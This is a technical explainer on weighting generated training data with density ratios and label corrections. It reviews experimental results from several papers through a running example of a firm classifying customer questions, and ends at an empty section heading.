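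Another option is to discard examples instead of weighting them. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class did change the networks' predictions, even after long training. In the example with short and long questions, the firm could match the real proportions by keeping all 2,000 long generated questions and a random 2,000 of the 8,000 short ones. This leaves 4,000 questions, fewer than the effective sample size of 6,400 with weights. The firm has to discard the questions once, before training. If it instead drew each batch from the full set in proportion to the weights, the average loss would be the same as with weighting, and the effect would probably fade in the same way.

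### Weights that change during training

Estimating weights and training a network can depend on each other. Good weights require features that matter for the task, but the network learns those features only by training with the weights. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* that when the weights are estimated first, any errors in them carry over directly into the trained model.

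Dynamic importance weighting, which Tongtong Fang and others proposed in 2020, alternates between the two tasks. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the current network on a batch of training examples and a batch of labelled real ones.
2. Summarise each example by its loss or by the output of a hidden layer.
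3. Choose weights that make the summaries of the training batch match those of the real batch.
4. Update the network with the weighted loss, and repeat with new batches.

A loss is a single number, so matching losses needs far fewer real examples than estimating a ratio over hundreds of features, but it ignores everything else about the input. If a short and a long question both have a loss of 0.2, they get the same weight, even if one is four times as under-represented as the other. Recalculating the weights also doesn't stop the effect of weighting from fading. Once the network fits every generated question, all their losses are close to zero and are little help in identifying which questions resemble real ones.

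### When real inputs fall outside the generated data

Neither fixed nor dynamic weights can help with a kind of input the generator never produces. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with four squares of points, where the training data cover the two on the left and the target data cover all four. If the labels on the right follow the same pattern as those on the left, weighting works well. If the pattern reverses, the weighted classifier is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

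Their solution, generalised importance weighting, uses labelled real examples to cover the gap. If α is the share of real data that falls within the support of the training data, the target loss is

α · E_Q[w · loss] + (1 − α) · (average loss on real inputs outside that support).

The weights in the first term refer only to the real inputs inside the support, so they average 1. Fang and colleagues separate these inputs from those outside the support by first training the network briefly on the training data, then fitting a one-class support vector machine to its hidden features to learn the region that the training examples occupy. They use the real examples inside this region to set the weights and add those outside it directly to the training set.

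In the earlier case where a tenth of customers paste an error message, 200 real questions would include about 20 with pasted messages. Together these would carry a tenth of the total weight, so each would count about 56 times as much as an average generated question. The classifier would learn something about pasted messages, but from only 20 examples.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. The training data contained only the digits 0 to 3, the test data contained all ten, and the real sample had two labelled examples of each digit. They also used coloured digits and a set of photographs with missing subclasses. The new method generally beat both dynamic weighting and training on the real sample alone. It tolerated some mistakes in sorting the real examples, though treating outside examples as inside did more harm than the reverse.

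These data sets had clear gaps, such as missing digits. If subtle artefacts make all generated images differ from real ones, the method might put almost every real example outside the region. The estimate of α would then be close to zero, and the firm would in effect train on its real sample alone. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a real sample that is not very small, and that using the same real examples for training and validation can cause overfitting that is hard to notice.

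### Frozen embeddings and full fine-tuning

The firm could keep a pretrained model fixed and train only a small classifier on its embeddings of the questions, or it could fine-tune the whole model by continuing to train all its parameters on the generated questions. Importance weighting is more likely to change what the small classifier learns.

A linear classifier with 400 features can usually fit random labels on up to about 800 examples, but not on 10,000. Unless the embeddings separate the generated classes almost perfectly, the classifier will get some questions wrong, and the weights will influence which ones. They will keep this influence however long training continues. The firm can check whether the classifier fits every example by training it without a penalty and measuring its training error. If the error is zero, the effect of the weights will depend on the penalty or the stopping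 time.

With full fine-tuning, the length of training matters more. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded there too, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so weights can still affect a model trained for the usual length of time. Byrd and Lipton also left out weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation that is common in practice and would probably have preserved more of the effect.

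A pretrained model may also need less correction, because it starts with features that work on many kinds of input. That may be why Jiao and colleagues' weighted method mostly did worse than ordinary training when the networks started from pretrained parameters. Their method also compresses the features, though, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

For full fine-tuning, it therefore makes sense to start without weights and treat a weighted run as an experiment. The firm should also train two unweighted models with different random seeds. If the weighted model disagrees with an unweighted one no more often than the two unweighted models disagree with each other, the weights have had no detectable effect. For a small classifier on frozen embeddings, weighting is worth trying from the start if the density ratio is not too uneven to estimate.

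## Has density-ratio weighting improved models trained on generated data?

Density-ratio weighting has improved models in some experiments on generated data and made them worse in others. The two most direct tests date from 2019 and 2021 and mostly used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN learns by producing examples that a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from real ones. Current language models are much better generators, so the effects may differ in size on the firm's questions.

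### Handwritten characters

Grover and colleagues tested weighting on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with over 1,600 classes and 20 images of each. They used 1,200 classes and up to 15 training images per class, so they had as many as 18,000 real images. Their GAN took a real image and produced a new version of the same character, which kept the original's label. A domain classifier supplied the weights, and another network then learned to recognise the characters from different mixtures of data:

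| Training data | Accuracy on real images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.0% | 0.1 |
| Generated only, equal weights | 44.3% | 0.5 |
| Generated only, density-ratio weights | 44.8% | 0.6 |
| Real and generated, equal weights | 66.0% | 0.4 |
| Real and generated, density-ratio weights | 68.2% | 0.2 |

Weighting made no clear difference when the network was trained only on generated images. The gain was 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. Even if the gain is real, it closes very little of the 22-point gap between training on generated data and training on real data. A likely reason is that weighting can emphasise the better generated images but cannot add variety that is missing from the GAN's output.

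Adding weighted generated images to the real ones raised accuracy by 2.2 points, nearly five times the standard error of the difference. Adding them without weights did not help. The real images cover whatever the GAN missed, so the weights only have to keep its poor images from lowering accuracy.

The firm has 300 real examples, whereas the Omniglot experiment had 18,000, though only 15 per class. The experiment also used the same real images to train the GAN, the domain classifier and the final network, whereas the firm's language model was trained on other data.

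Grover and colleagues also ranked the generated images by weight and inspected six classes. The lowest-ranked images looked worse in four classes, but in the other two the domain classifier gave low weights to reasonable images, in one case perhaps because of a tiny blurred speck. Such a speck identifies an image as generated but hardly affects its value for training.

Another of their experiments shows how much the scale of the weights can matter. They used 10,000 generated images to estimate the averages of 2,048 image features in real photographs. For one generator, PixelCNN++, raw density-ratio weights more than doubled the mean squared error, from 0.0116 with equal weights to 0.0257, but self-normalising the same weights reduced it to 0.0046. For a second generator, SNGAN, the raw and self-normalised weights gave similar errors (0.0015 and 0.0016), both lower than the error with equal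 weights (0.0026).

### Simulated robots

Grover and colleagues also used weights to predict how well a robot controller would perform. They trained a neural network to simulate the robot's movements, ran the controller in that simulation for 100 steps at a time, and added up the rewards. Small errors in the simulated movements accumulate over a run, so they used a domain classifier to distinguish real from simulated movements and weighted each run by the product of the weights of its steps.

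| Task | True total reward | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 ± 3.2 | 25.7 ± 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 ± 0.8 | 217.8 ± 4.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 ± 28 | 9,372 ± 375 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Weighting brought all three estimates closer to the truth, each by more than twice the standard error of the change. On Swimmer, the estimate went from 64 too high to 11 too low. On HumanoidStandup, weighting removed only a sixth of the error and made the standard error 13 times larger.

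Real data were probably not scarce in this experiment, since the domain classifier trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 250 movements. The experiment also did not include training a controller on weighted data. Its results support using weighting to estimate an average, such as a fixed classifier's error rate, which is easier than training a model.

### Street scenes and film descriptions

Two other projects applied density-ratio weights to generated data, but neither isolates their effect on a model trained with them.

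In *KLIEP-based Density Ratio Estimation for Semantically Consistent Synthetic to Real Images Adaptation*, Savkin and Tombari (2021) wanted to train a network to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. They had almost 25,000 labelled frames from a computer game and 5,000 real frames from the Cityscapes dataset. Translation networks can make game images look real, but they sometimes paint trees into the sky, which makes the pixel labels wrong. Savkin and Tombari used KLIEP to give more weight to game images that resembled real ones when they trained the translation network. They did not use these weights to train the labelling network.

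The closest unweighted comparison is CycleGAN, a translation network with the same basic training objective. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Training images | Score with DRN26 | Score with DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Game images, untranslated | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| CycleGAN, no weights | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| CyCADA, no weights | 38.8 | 48.7 |
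| KLIEP-weighted translation | 39.7 | 48.1 |
| Real images | 67.4 | 75.6 |

The weighted version beat CycleGAN by 7.3 points with one labelling network and by 2.1 with the other. CyCADA, which adds a different safeguard against changes in content, did about as well without importance weights. Savkin and Tombari reported the best snapshot from each training run and gave no standard errors, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

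Their second experiment is a better test of whether the weights are informative. They sorted the game images by weight into three equal groups and trained a separate translation network on each. Each network then translated the full set of game images, and they trained a labelling network on each translated set. The labelling networks scored 27.9 for the low-weight group, 28.3 for the middle group and 30.2 for the high-weight group. This suggests the high-weight images were more useful, but the experiment had only one run per group and no randomly chosen group for comparison.

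In *RAG-VISUALREC*, Tourani, Nazary and Deldjoo (2026) applied weights to generated text. They had language models write film descriptions for a recommender system and scored each description on six measures, including length, fluency and agreement with known facts about the film. They used a domain classifier on these scores to estimate the density ratio between human-written and generated descriptions, and limited the ratio to a fixed range. Six features are few enough to estimate the ratio from a small real sample, but they leave out most of what a text says.

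The density ratio has much less effect in this scheme than in ordinary weighted training. A separate formula first sets the share of a film's total weight that goes to generated text, between 15% and 85%. The density ratio only divides that share among the film's generated descriptions, and the small study has at most two per film. If only one passes the quality checks, it receives the whole share whatever its ratio. Tourani and colleagues call this part of their work a toy study and chose not to rerun the recommender with and without the weighting, so the study does not show whether the weights improved recommendations.

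### Tests with 120 to 1,100 real examples

The test closest to the firm's situation comes from research on privacy. *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ghalebikesabi, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) studies data owners who release generated records in place of real ones. The owner adds random noise while training the generator, so the released data reveal little about any one person. The noise also distorts the data, and weights might correct some of the distortion.

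Their small data sets included Iris (150 flowers), Boston (506 housing records), Breast (569 tumours) and Banknote (1,372 genuine and forged notes). In each run they followed these steps:

1. Keep a random 80% of the real rows for training and the rest for testing. This leaves 120 training rows for Iris and about 1,100 for Banknote.
2. Train a generator on the training rows and produce the same number of generated rows.
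3. Train a domain classifier on both sets and convert its output into weights.
4. Train a small neural network on the weighted generated rows and test it on the held-out real ones.

They repeated this ten times for each combination of data set, generator and weighting method. Some of their weights also contained privacy noise, which a firm that keeps its data in-house does not need. The results below therefore use weights without noise, from either a logistic regression or a small neural network.

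The generators in the next table had strong privacy noise. DPGAN and DPCGAN are GANs, and PrivBayes builds each row from a chain of conditional probabilities. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Data set and generator | Equal weights | Logistic weights | Network weights |
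|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, DPGAN | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.04 |
| Breast, DPCGAN | 0.68 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
| Breast, PrivBayes | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.07 |
| Banknote, DPGAN | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Banknote, DPCGAN | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |
| Banknote, PrivBayes | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |

The paper's supplement reports these numbers with the names DPGAN and DPCGAN swapped, so one set of labels must be wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between weighted and unweighted training.

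On the Breast dataset with DPGAN, network weights raised the score from 0.64 to 0.77, or 2.3 times the standard error of the difference. On the Banknote dataset with DPGAN, logistic weights lowered it from 0.85 to 0.82, a drop of about one standard error that could easily be chance. The largest gain in the table, from 0.76 to 0.91, came from logistic weights on Banknote with PrivBayes.

The firm's problem doesn't involve privacy noise, so the generators without it are more relevant. Results for Boston are measured by the mean squared error of the predicted house prices, where lower is better.

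| Data set | Real training rows | Measure | Equal weights | Logistic weights | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | ROC-AUC | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.08 |
| Boston | about 405 | Squared error | 1.45 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Breast | about 455 | ROC-AUC | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.13 |
| Banknote | about 1,100 | ROC-AUC | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |

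The gains on Boston are at least four standard errors. The gain from network weights on Iris is about two standard errors, and the other differences are within the noise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues ran these generators a second time alongside a weaker privacy setting. The generators have no privacy noise, so the setting should not affect them. The unweighted Breast score was 0.68 in the first batch and 0.62 in the second, so an average over ten runs can move by 0.06 with no change in method.

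These GANs were also poor generators. On Breast, both GANs with weak privacy noise scored about 0.98 without weights, while the GAN with no noise scored only 0.62 to 0.68. The noise-free GAN had probably trained badly, which left a lot for the weights to correct.

### Why weights sometimes hurt

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attribute the losses to a tradeoff between bias and variance. If the generated data already closely resemble the real data, there is little bias to remove, and the variance from estimating the weights can exceed the benefit. Their example is the Boston dataset with PrivBayes under strong privacy noise, where logistic weights raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.25.

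This explanation is best supported by the results on Breast, where one of the GANs with weak privacy noise already scored 0.979 without weights. Network weights lowered its score to 0.958, a drop of slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference. The explanation fits other results less well. With the same generator, network weights improved the Boston result from 0.20 to 0.17. On Banknote with DPCGAN, both kinds of weights lowered a score of only 0.69, although a generator that poor should have left room for improvement.

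In that last case, the weights did make the generated data more like the real data. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, fell from 0.74 to 0.43 with logistic weights and 0.39 with network weights. But the classifier's score also fell, by little more than one standard error, so a closer match does not guarantee a better model. Xu (2026) describes a related gap in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, where models trained on generated tables predicted well but the tables distorted estimates of a treatment's average effect.

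### Which gains exceed the noise

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues conclude that weighting mostly improved performance, and that the best result for each data set nearly always used weights. The second finding is weak evidence for weighting, because they tried up to six kinds of weights in each setting. The best of six noisy scores will often be higher than a single unweighted score even if weighting has no effect.

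For a fairer count, the table below compares each kind of noise-free weight with equal weights in every setting, using the prediction scores on the four data sets. A difference counts as clear if it is larger than twice its standard error, calculated as if the two sets of runs were independent.

| Generators | Comparisons | Better with weights | Worse with weights | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
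|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Strong privacy noise | 22 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak privacy noise | 22 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

If weighting had no effect, about three of the 52 differences would pass this threshold by chance, with gains and losses equally likely. Nine gains and one loss passed it, which is evidence that weighting can help, but most of the differences are too small to interpret. Four of the nine gains come from GANs on the Boston data, so the nine are not independent.

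The kind of domain classifier made some difference. Weights from a neural network beat equal weights in 19 of 26 comparisons, while weights from logistic regression beat them in 14. The networks had at most 30 input features, so this result is not a good reason to prefer a network for an embedding with hundreds of features.

Weighting helped most where the unweighted generated data trained very poor models, but a better generator often helped more. On Boston, weights cut the error of the noise-free GAN from 1.45 to 0.63, but PrivBayes reached 0.20 without weights and with strong privacy noise. On Breast, DPGAN with network weights reached 0.77, compared with 0.84 for unweighted PrivBayes. Banknote is a partial exception, because under strong privacy noise PrivBayes with logistic weights reached 0.91 and the best unweighted generator only 0.85. However, a GAN with weak privacy noise reached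 0.90 without weights. The firm should therefore try to improve its prompts first, then test whether weighting adds anything.

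## What if the generated labels are wrong as well?

Density-ratio weights assume that a question has the same chance of each label in both distributions. A language model that files late parcels under "refund" breaks this assumption. The full ratio between the two distributions has two factors:

**p(x, y)/q(x, y) = p(x)/q(x) × p(y|x)/q(y|x)**

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the density ratio from the earlier sections, and p(y|x)/q(y|x) is the label ratio, which compares how often input x has label y in real and generated data. Weighting by their product makes the weighted average over generated data equal the average over real data even when p(y|x) and q(y|x) differ, as long as every combination of input and label in the real data can also occur in the generated data.

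### How input weights treat wrong labels

Suppose the language model mislabels 2% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones. Its 10,000 questions then include 160 short and 400 long ones with wrong labels, or 5.6% of the total. With the density-ratio weights of 0.625 and 2.5, the 160 count as 100 and the 400 count as 1,000. Wrong labels then make up 11% of the total weight, about twice their original share. The weights would reduce that share only if the language model mislabelled short questions at a higher rate than long ones. But a generator may well make more mistakes on the kinds of question it rarely writes, which get the largest weights.

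The label ratio corrects the mistakes themselves. Take long questions about late parcels, and suppose the two sources label them like this:

| Label | Share in real data | Share in generated data | Label ratio | Full weight (× 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Refund | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Input weights alone leave "refund" with 40% of the weight on these questions, while the full weights reduce its share to the correct 10%.

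Weighting cannot change a label, however. If the language model labelled every question about a late parcel "refund", no generated example would have the correct label, "delivery", and the label ratio for "delivery" would require dividing by zero. If the text of a question fully determines its label, the correct weight for a mislabelled example is zero, so weighting amounts to deleting those examples and scaling up the rest.

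### IMP-Loss and DIMP-Loss

Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, estimate the label ratio with two classifiers:

1. Train one classifier on the small real sample. Its predicted probability P̂′(y|x) estimates p(y|x). They call it the quality checker.
2. Train another on the generated set. Its prediction Q̂(y|x) estimates q(y|x). They call it the diversity checker.
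3. Give each generated example the weight P̂′(yᵢ|xᵢ)/Q̂(yᵢ|xᵢ).
4. Train the final classifier on the generated set with these weights and the usual logarithmic loss.

This method is called IMP-Loss. A second version, DIMP-Loss, replaces Q̂ with the current prediction of the model being trained, so the weights change at every step. Kuo and colleagues derive it by asking which generated example would, after one training step, most improve the model's predictions on the real sample. DIMP-Loss needs one fewer training run than IMP-Loss. On about 10,000 generated sentences, ordinary training took 333 seconds, DIMP-Loss 372 and IMP-Loss 733.

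The derivation of IMP-Loss assumes that q(x) is approximately p(x), because good prompts make the generated inputs resemble real ones. The method therefore corrects for errors in the labels but not for differences in the inputs, which covariate-shift weighting handles. Mehri and colleagues measured gaps between real and simulated users, which are a reason to doubt the assumption. The firm could multiply the two ratios to correct for both problems, but it would have to estimate both ratios from the same 200 real questions, and the errors in those estimates would multiply too. Kuo and colleagues did not test this combination.

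IMP-Loss has an odd property in theory. If Q̂ is accurate and there is unlimited generated data, the weighted loss becomes

Σ q(x) Σ P̂′(y|x) · loss(x, y),

which is lowest when the final classifier copies the quality checker, mistakes included. That would make the generated labels useless. In practice the diversity checker scores the same examples it trained on, so it probably gives most of their labels a probability close to 1. The weight is then roughly P̂′(yᵢ|xᵢ), which keeps the generator's labels but reduces the influence of those the quality checker finds implausible.

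With DIMP-Loss, the model's predictions are a compromise between the generator's and the quality checker's. If each training step treats the current weights as constants, the predictions settle at values proportional to √(q(y|x) · P̂′(y|x)). In the late-parcel example, where the generator gives "delivery" a probability of 60%, a model trained with a perfect checker would give it 79%, still short of the correct 90%. The perfect checker alone would be more accurate, but real checkers make mistakes. When their mistakes differ from the generator's, a compromise can be more accurate than either.

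### Results on three text tasks

Kuo and colleagues tested both losses on three tasks: the sentiment of financial news (Financial Phrasebank), irony in tweets (Tweet Irony), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). Their small real samples had 242, 200 and 408 examples. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones, saw eight of these at a time and wrote 10,012, 3,000 and 3,005 new examples. All the trained classifiers were versions of BERT. The table gives accuracy on real test data in per cent:

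| Training data and method | Financial | Tweet Irony | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No training:** GPT-3.5 with eight examples | 79.5 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| **Small real sample:** equal weights (the quality checker) | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Focal loss | 78.5 | 67.7 | 73.1 |
| DIMP-Loss | 79.9 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| **Generated data:** equal weights | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Focal loss | 79.3 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
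| Hu and others | 71.7 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| SunGen | 80.5 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| IMP-Loss | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| DIMP-Loss | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Quality checker only, no denominator | 81.4 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| **Large real set:** equal weights | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |
| Focal loss | 85.0 | 67.6 | 80.4 |
| Hu and others | 80.2 | 60.3 | 71.4 |
| SunGen | 84.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| IMP-Loss | 85.3 | 70.2 | 81.3 |
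| DIMP-Loss | 85.4 | 69.0 | 82.8 |

Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly. SunGen and the method of Hu and others learn their weights from the loss on real examples.

On Financial Phrasebank, a classifier trained on 10,012 equally weighted generated sentences did slightly worse than one trained on 242 real sentences. The two new losses closed about two thirds of the gap between training on equally weighted generated data and training on 3,392 real sentences. On MRPC, they closed a little over 40% of the corresponding gap.

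Tweet Irony is harder to interpret. Generated tweets trained a better classifier than 2,862 real ones did, so performance with the large real set is not an upper limit. IMP-Loss added five points even though its quality checker was only 62.5% accurate on a two-way choice. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the method does not need a good checker. But such a weak checker can identify few wrong labels, so some of the gain may have another cause.

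The results on real data also suggest another cause for the gains. DIMP-Loss beat equal weights by 1.8, 6.5 and 1.7 points when the classifier trained only on the small real sample, which had no distribution shift to correct. Kuo and colleagues show that DIMP-Loss is closely related to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's predicted probabilities, combined with a penalty on overconfidence. Distillation and the penalty can both help even when there is no shift.

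Without the denominator, both losses have the same weight, P̂′(yᵢ|xᵢ). This weight alone gave 4.0 of IMP-Loss's 4.7-point gain on Financial Phrasebank and 2.7 of 3.8 on MRPC, but only 0.8 of 5.0 on Tweet Irony. The denominator lowered accuracy when the diversity checker, the model that estimates it, was too small. With a larger version of BERT as the final classifier and a smaller diversity checker, IMP-Loss reached 74.2% on Tweet Irony, compared with 78.8% without weights. DIMP-Loss, which needs no diversity checker, reached 81.3%.

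In a separate test of label errors, Kuo and colleagues randomly swapped some labels in the real training sets and added duplicates and unrelated text. DIMP-Loss raised accuracy from 78.4% to 82.6% on Financial Phrasebank, from 60.5% to 64.2% on Tweet Irony and from 74.0% to 76.6% on MRPC. The swapped labels received lower weights on average. However, random swaps are easier to detect than the consistent mistakes a language model is likely to make.

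The reported gains are probably somewhat too large. The tables give the best of four runs for each method, and the same small real sample was used to supply the prompts, train the quality checker and decide when to stop training. Sampling error in the test sets alone is 1.1 to 1.5 points per figure. Most of the gains over equal weighting of the generated data are large enough to remain after allowing for these problems, but IMP-Loss's 1.6-point lead over SunGen on Financial Phrasebank may not be.

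### Errors that the real sample cannot reveal

Any such correction depends on real labels for the kinds of question the generator mislabels. Suppose none of the firm's 200 real questions mentions gift cards, and the language model writes 100 questions about them, all labelled "refund". The firm's staff might also label them "refund", or they might choose "payment", and the firm's data would look the same in either case.

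Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, prove this for linear models. They write the generated labels as

y = Xθ* + d + noise,

where X contains the generated inputs, θ* is the true parameter vector and d is the systematic label error. Let v be a direction in which the real inputs do not vary at all, so that the real data say nothing about it. Replacing θ* with θ* + cv and d with d − cXv leaves every observed label distribution unchanged, for any number c. The two changes cancel in the generated data, and the real data are unaffected. No method can tell from the data which version is true.

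In one case in their proof, this ambiguity determines whether the generated data help. Let +1 stand for "refund" and −1 for "payment". The real sample contains no information about gift cards, so a model trained only on it predicts 0, and its squared error is 1 whichever label is correct. After training on the generated labels, the model predicts +1, and its squared error is 0 if those labels are right and 4 if they are wrong.

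Small samples often have such gaps. If a kind of question makes up 1% of what customers send, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 200 contains none of them, and at 0.5% the chance is 37%. A pretrained quality checker will still produce a probability for gift-card questions, but that probability is based on similarities to other text, not on evidence about how the firm labels them. The firm can resolve the ambiguity by labelling a few real gift-card questions.

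### Subtracting the bias

The firm can measure how wrong the generated labels are and subtract the error, instead of weighting the labels. This requires machine labels on real questions. Suppose the firm has an archive of 10,000 unlabelled customer messages. A language model labels all of them, as well as the 200 questions that staff have already labelled.

The firm might want to know what share of messages are about refunds, and the language model might label 30% of the archive that way. On the 200 labelled questions, the model gives that label to 32% and the staff give it to 26%, so the model's estimate is about six points too high. Subtracting six points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24%. If the model and the staff disagree on a tenth of the questions, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for an estimate from the staff's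 labels alone.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form:

estimate = λ · (average machine label in the archive) + average over the labelled sample of (real label − λ · machine label).

The example uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the machine labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the machine labels are, and a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than that of the real labels alone. In one application in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026), 10% of each group in randomised experiments had real labels. The paper's version of the method reduced the variance by 15.3% to 45.6% across 14 outcomes, which is like having 18% to 84% more real labels.

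The same idea works for a training loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, minimise

**average over all inputs of loss(x, ŷ) + average over the labelled sample of [loss(x, y) − loss(x, ŷ)]**,

where ŷ is the machine label and y the real one. The term in square brackets is the residual. If the labelled inputs are a random sample of all the inputs, the machine-label losses cancel on average and the expected loss under the real labels remains.

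The correction can make training unstable. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to leaving the machine labels of unlabelled inputs alone and replacing those of labelled inputs with

ŷ + (N/n) · (y − ŷ),

where N is the number of inputs and n is how many have real labels. For the firm, N/n is 10,200/200 = 51. If the language model gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and the staff agree that it is a refund, the target becomes 0.7 + 51 × 0.3 = 16, although a probability cannot exceed 1. A flexible network can then push the loss towards minus infinity by memorising the 200 labelled questions, much as neural ratio estimators do. The theory of Pham and colleagues rules this out by requiring bounded outputs. A small classifier on frozen embeddings, with a penalty, is therefore a safer choice than full fine-tuning.

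They also warn against training the machine labeller on the labels that correct it. The labeller would fit those labels, so the residuals would shrink towards zero while its errors on other inputs remained. A fixed language model avoids this, as long as the labelled examples in its prompt are not also used to correct it.

### Why generated questions are harder to correct

Residual correction works because each real question has both a real and a machine label. The firm cannot get the same benefit by comparing separate sets of real and generated questions. If it subtracts the average generated loss from the average real loss and adds the difference to the average generated loss, the generated data cancel out and only the average real loss remains.

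Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, avoid this cancellation when one class is much rarer than the other. They generate examples of both classes, measure the difference between real and generated loss on the common class, and add that difference to the generated loss on the rare class. The firm might measure the difference on its many delivery questions and apply it to payout questions. This assumes that the generator distorts both classes in the same way, which is hard to check with only a few real examples of the rare class.

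The firm can also have the language model label both the generated and the real questions from their text alone, even if the model wrote each generated question for a given label. The firm can then minimise the density-weighted loss on the generated questions plus the average residual on the real ones. This objective is unbiased if the density ratio is correct. But errors in the weights affect the whole generated loss, so accurate machine labels do not make up for bad weights. If the firm has an archive of real messages, having the model label those instead avoids the problem, because they need no density ratio.

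### Double robustness

Even with an archive, the labelled questions may not be a random sample of it. Suppose the archive is half short and half long questions, but staff labelled mostly easy ones, so 80% of the labelled sample is short. If the language model mislabels 2% of short questions and 20% of long ones, its error rate is 5.6% in the labelled sample but 11% in the archive. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the original method can fail in this way when the choice of what to label depends on the inputs.

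Weighting each residual by the density ratio between the archive and the labelled sample fixes this. The weights here are 0.625 for short questions and 2.5 for long ones, which gives the correct 11%. The estimate is doubly robust: it is right if either the weights or the machine labels are right, because correct weights remove any labelling bias, and correct machine labels make every residual zero whatever the weights are.

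If the weights and the generated labels are both slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. With weights of 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, the estimated error rate is 9.2%, which is 1.8 points too low. If the language model made half as many mistakes, the estimate would be off by 0.9 points with the same weights.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives a doubly robust method for predicting a model's loss on a new population without labels from it. The method combines a model of the expected loss with weighted residuals from the source population. On hospital records, its estimates were closer to the true loss than those of methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing labels. However, it assumes that the label rule is the same in both populations, so if the firm used generated data as the source, the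 method could compensate for imperfect weights but not for wrong labels.

### Tests with biased AI feedback

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted residuals to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses in which the better one is marked. An AI judge marks most pairs, and a smaller set has more reliable labels. The weights adjust for differences in the kinds of response the two sets contain. In the paper's bound on the final model's shortfall, the effect of errors in the weights is multiplied by the square root of the rate at which the judge disagrees with people.

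For the experiments they deliberately biased the judges, for example towards longer summaries. The judges agreed with the reliable labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the pairs had reliable labels. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text, in per cent:

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Residual correction | Reliable labels for every pair |
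|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summarising posts | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training with only reliable labels. The 95% margins are about one point for the first two tasks and two points for dialogue, and do not include variation between training runs. The "reliable" labels came from other models rather than people, and the same models judged the results. A judge that played no part in training also preferred the corrected models on summaries (74.1% against 71.9%) and dialogue (55.4% against 53.8%).

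The density ratio contributed little. On summaries, setting it to 1 lowered the win rate only from 74.6% to 74.0%, a drop smaller than the margin of error, so most of the improvement came from the residuals. The gain also depended on having enough reliable labels. With 5% of the pairs reliably labelled, the correction added 2.4 points according to the judge that supplied those labels but only 0.4 according to the separate judge. That 5% was about 740 pairs, more than three times the firm's 200 labels.

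## Can weights be learned from the loss on real examples?

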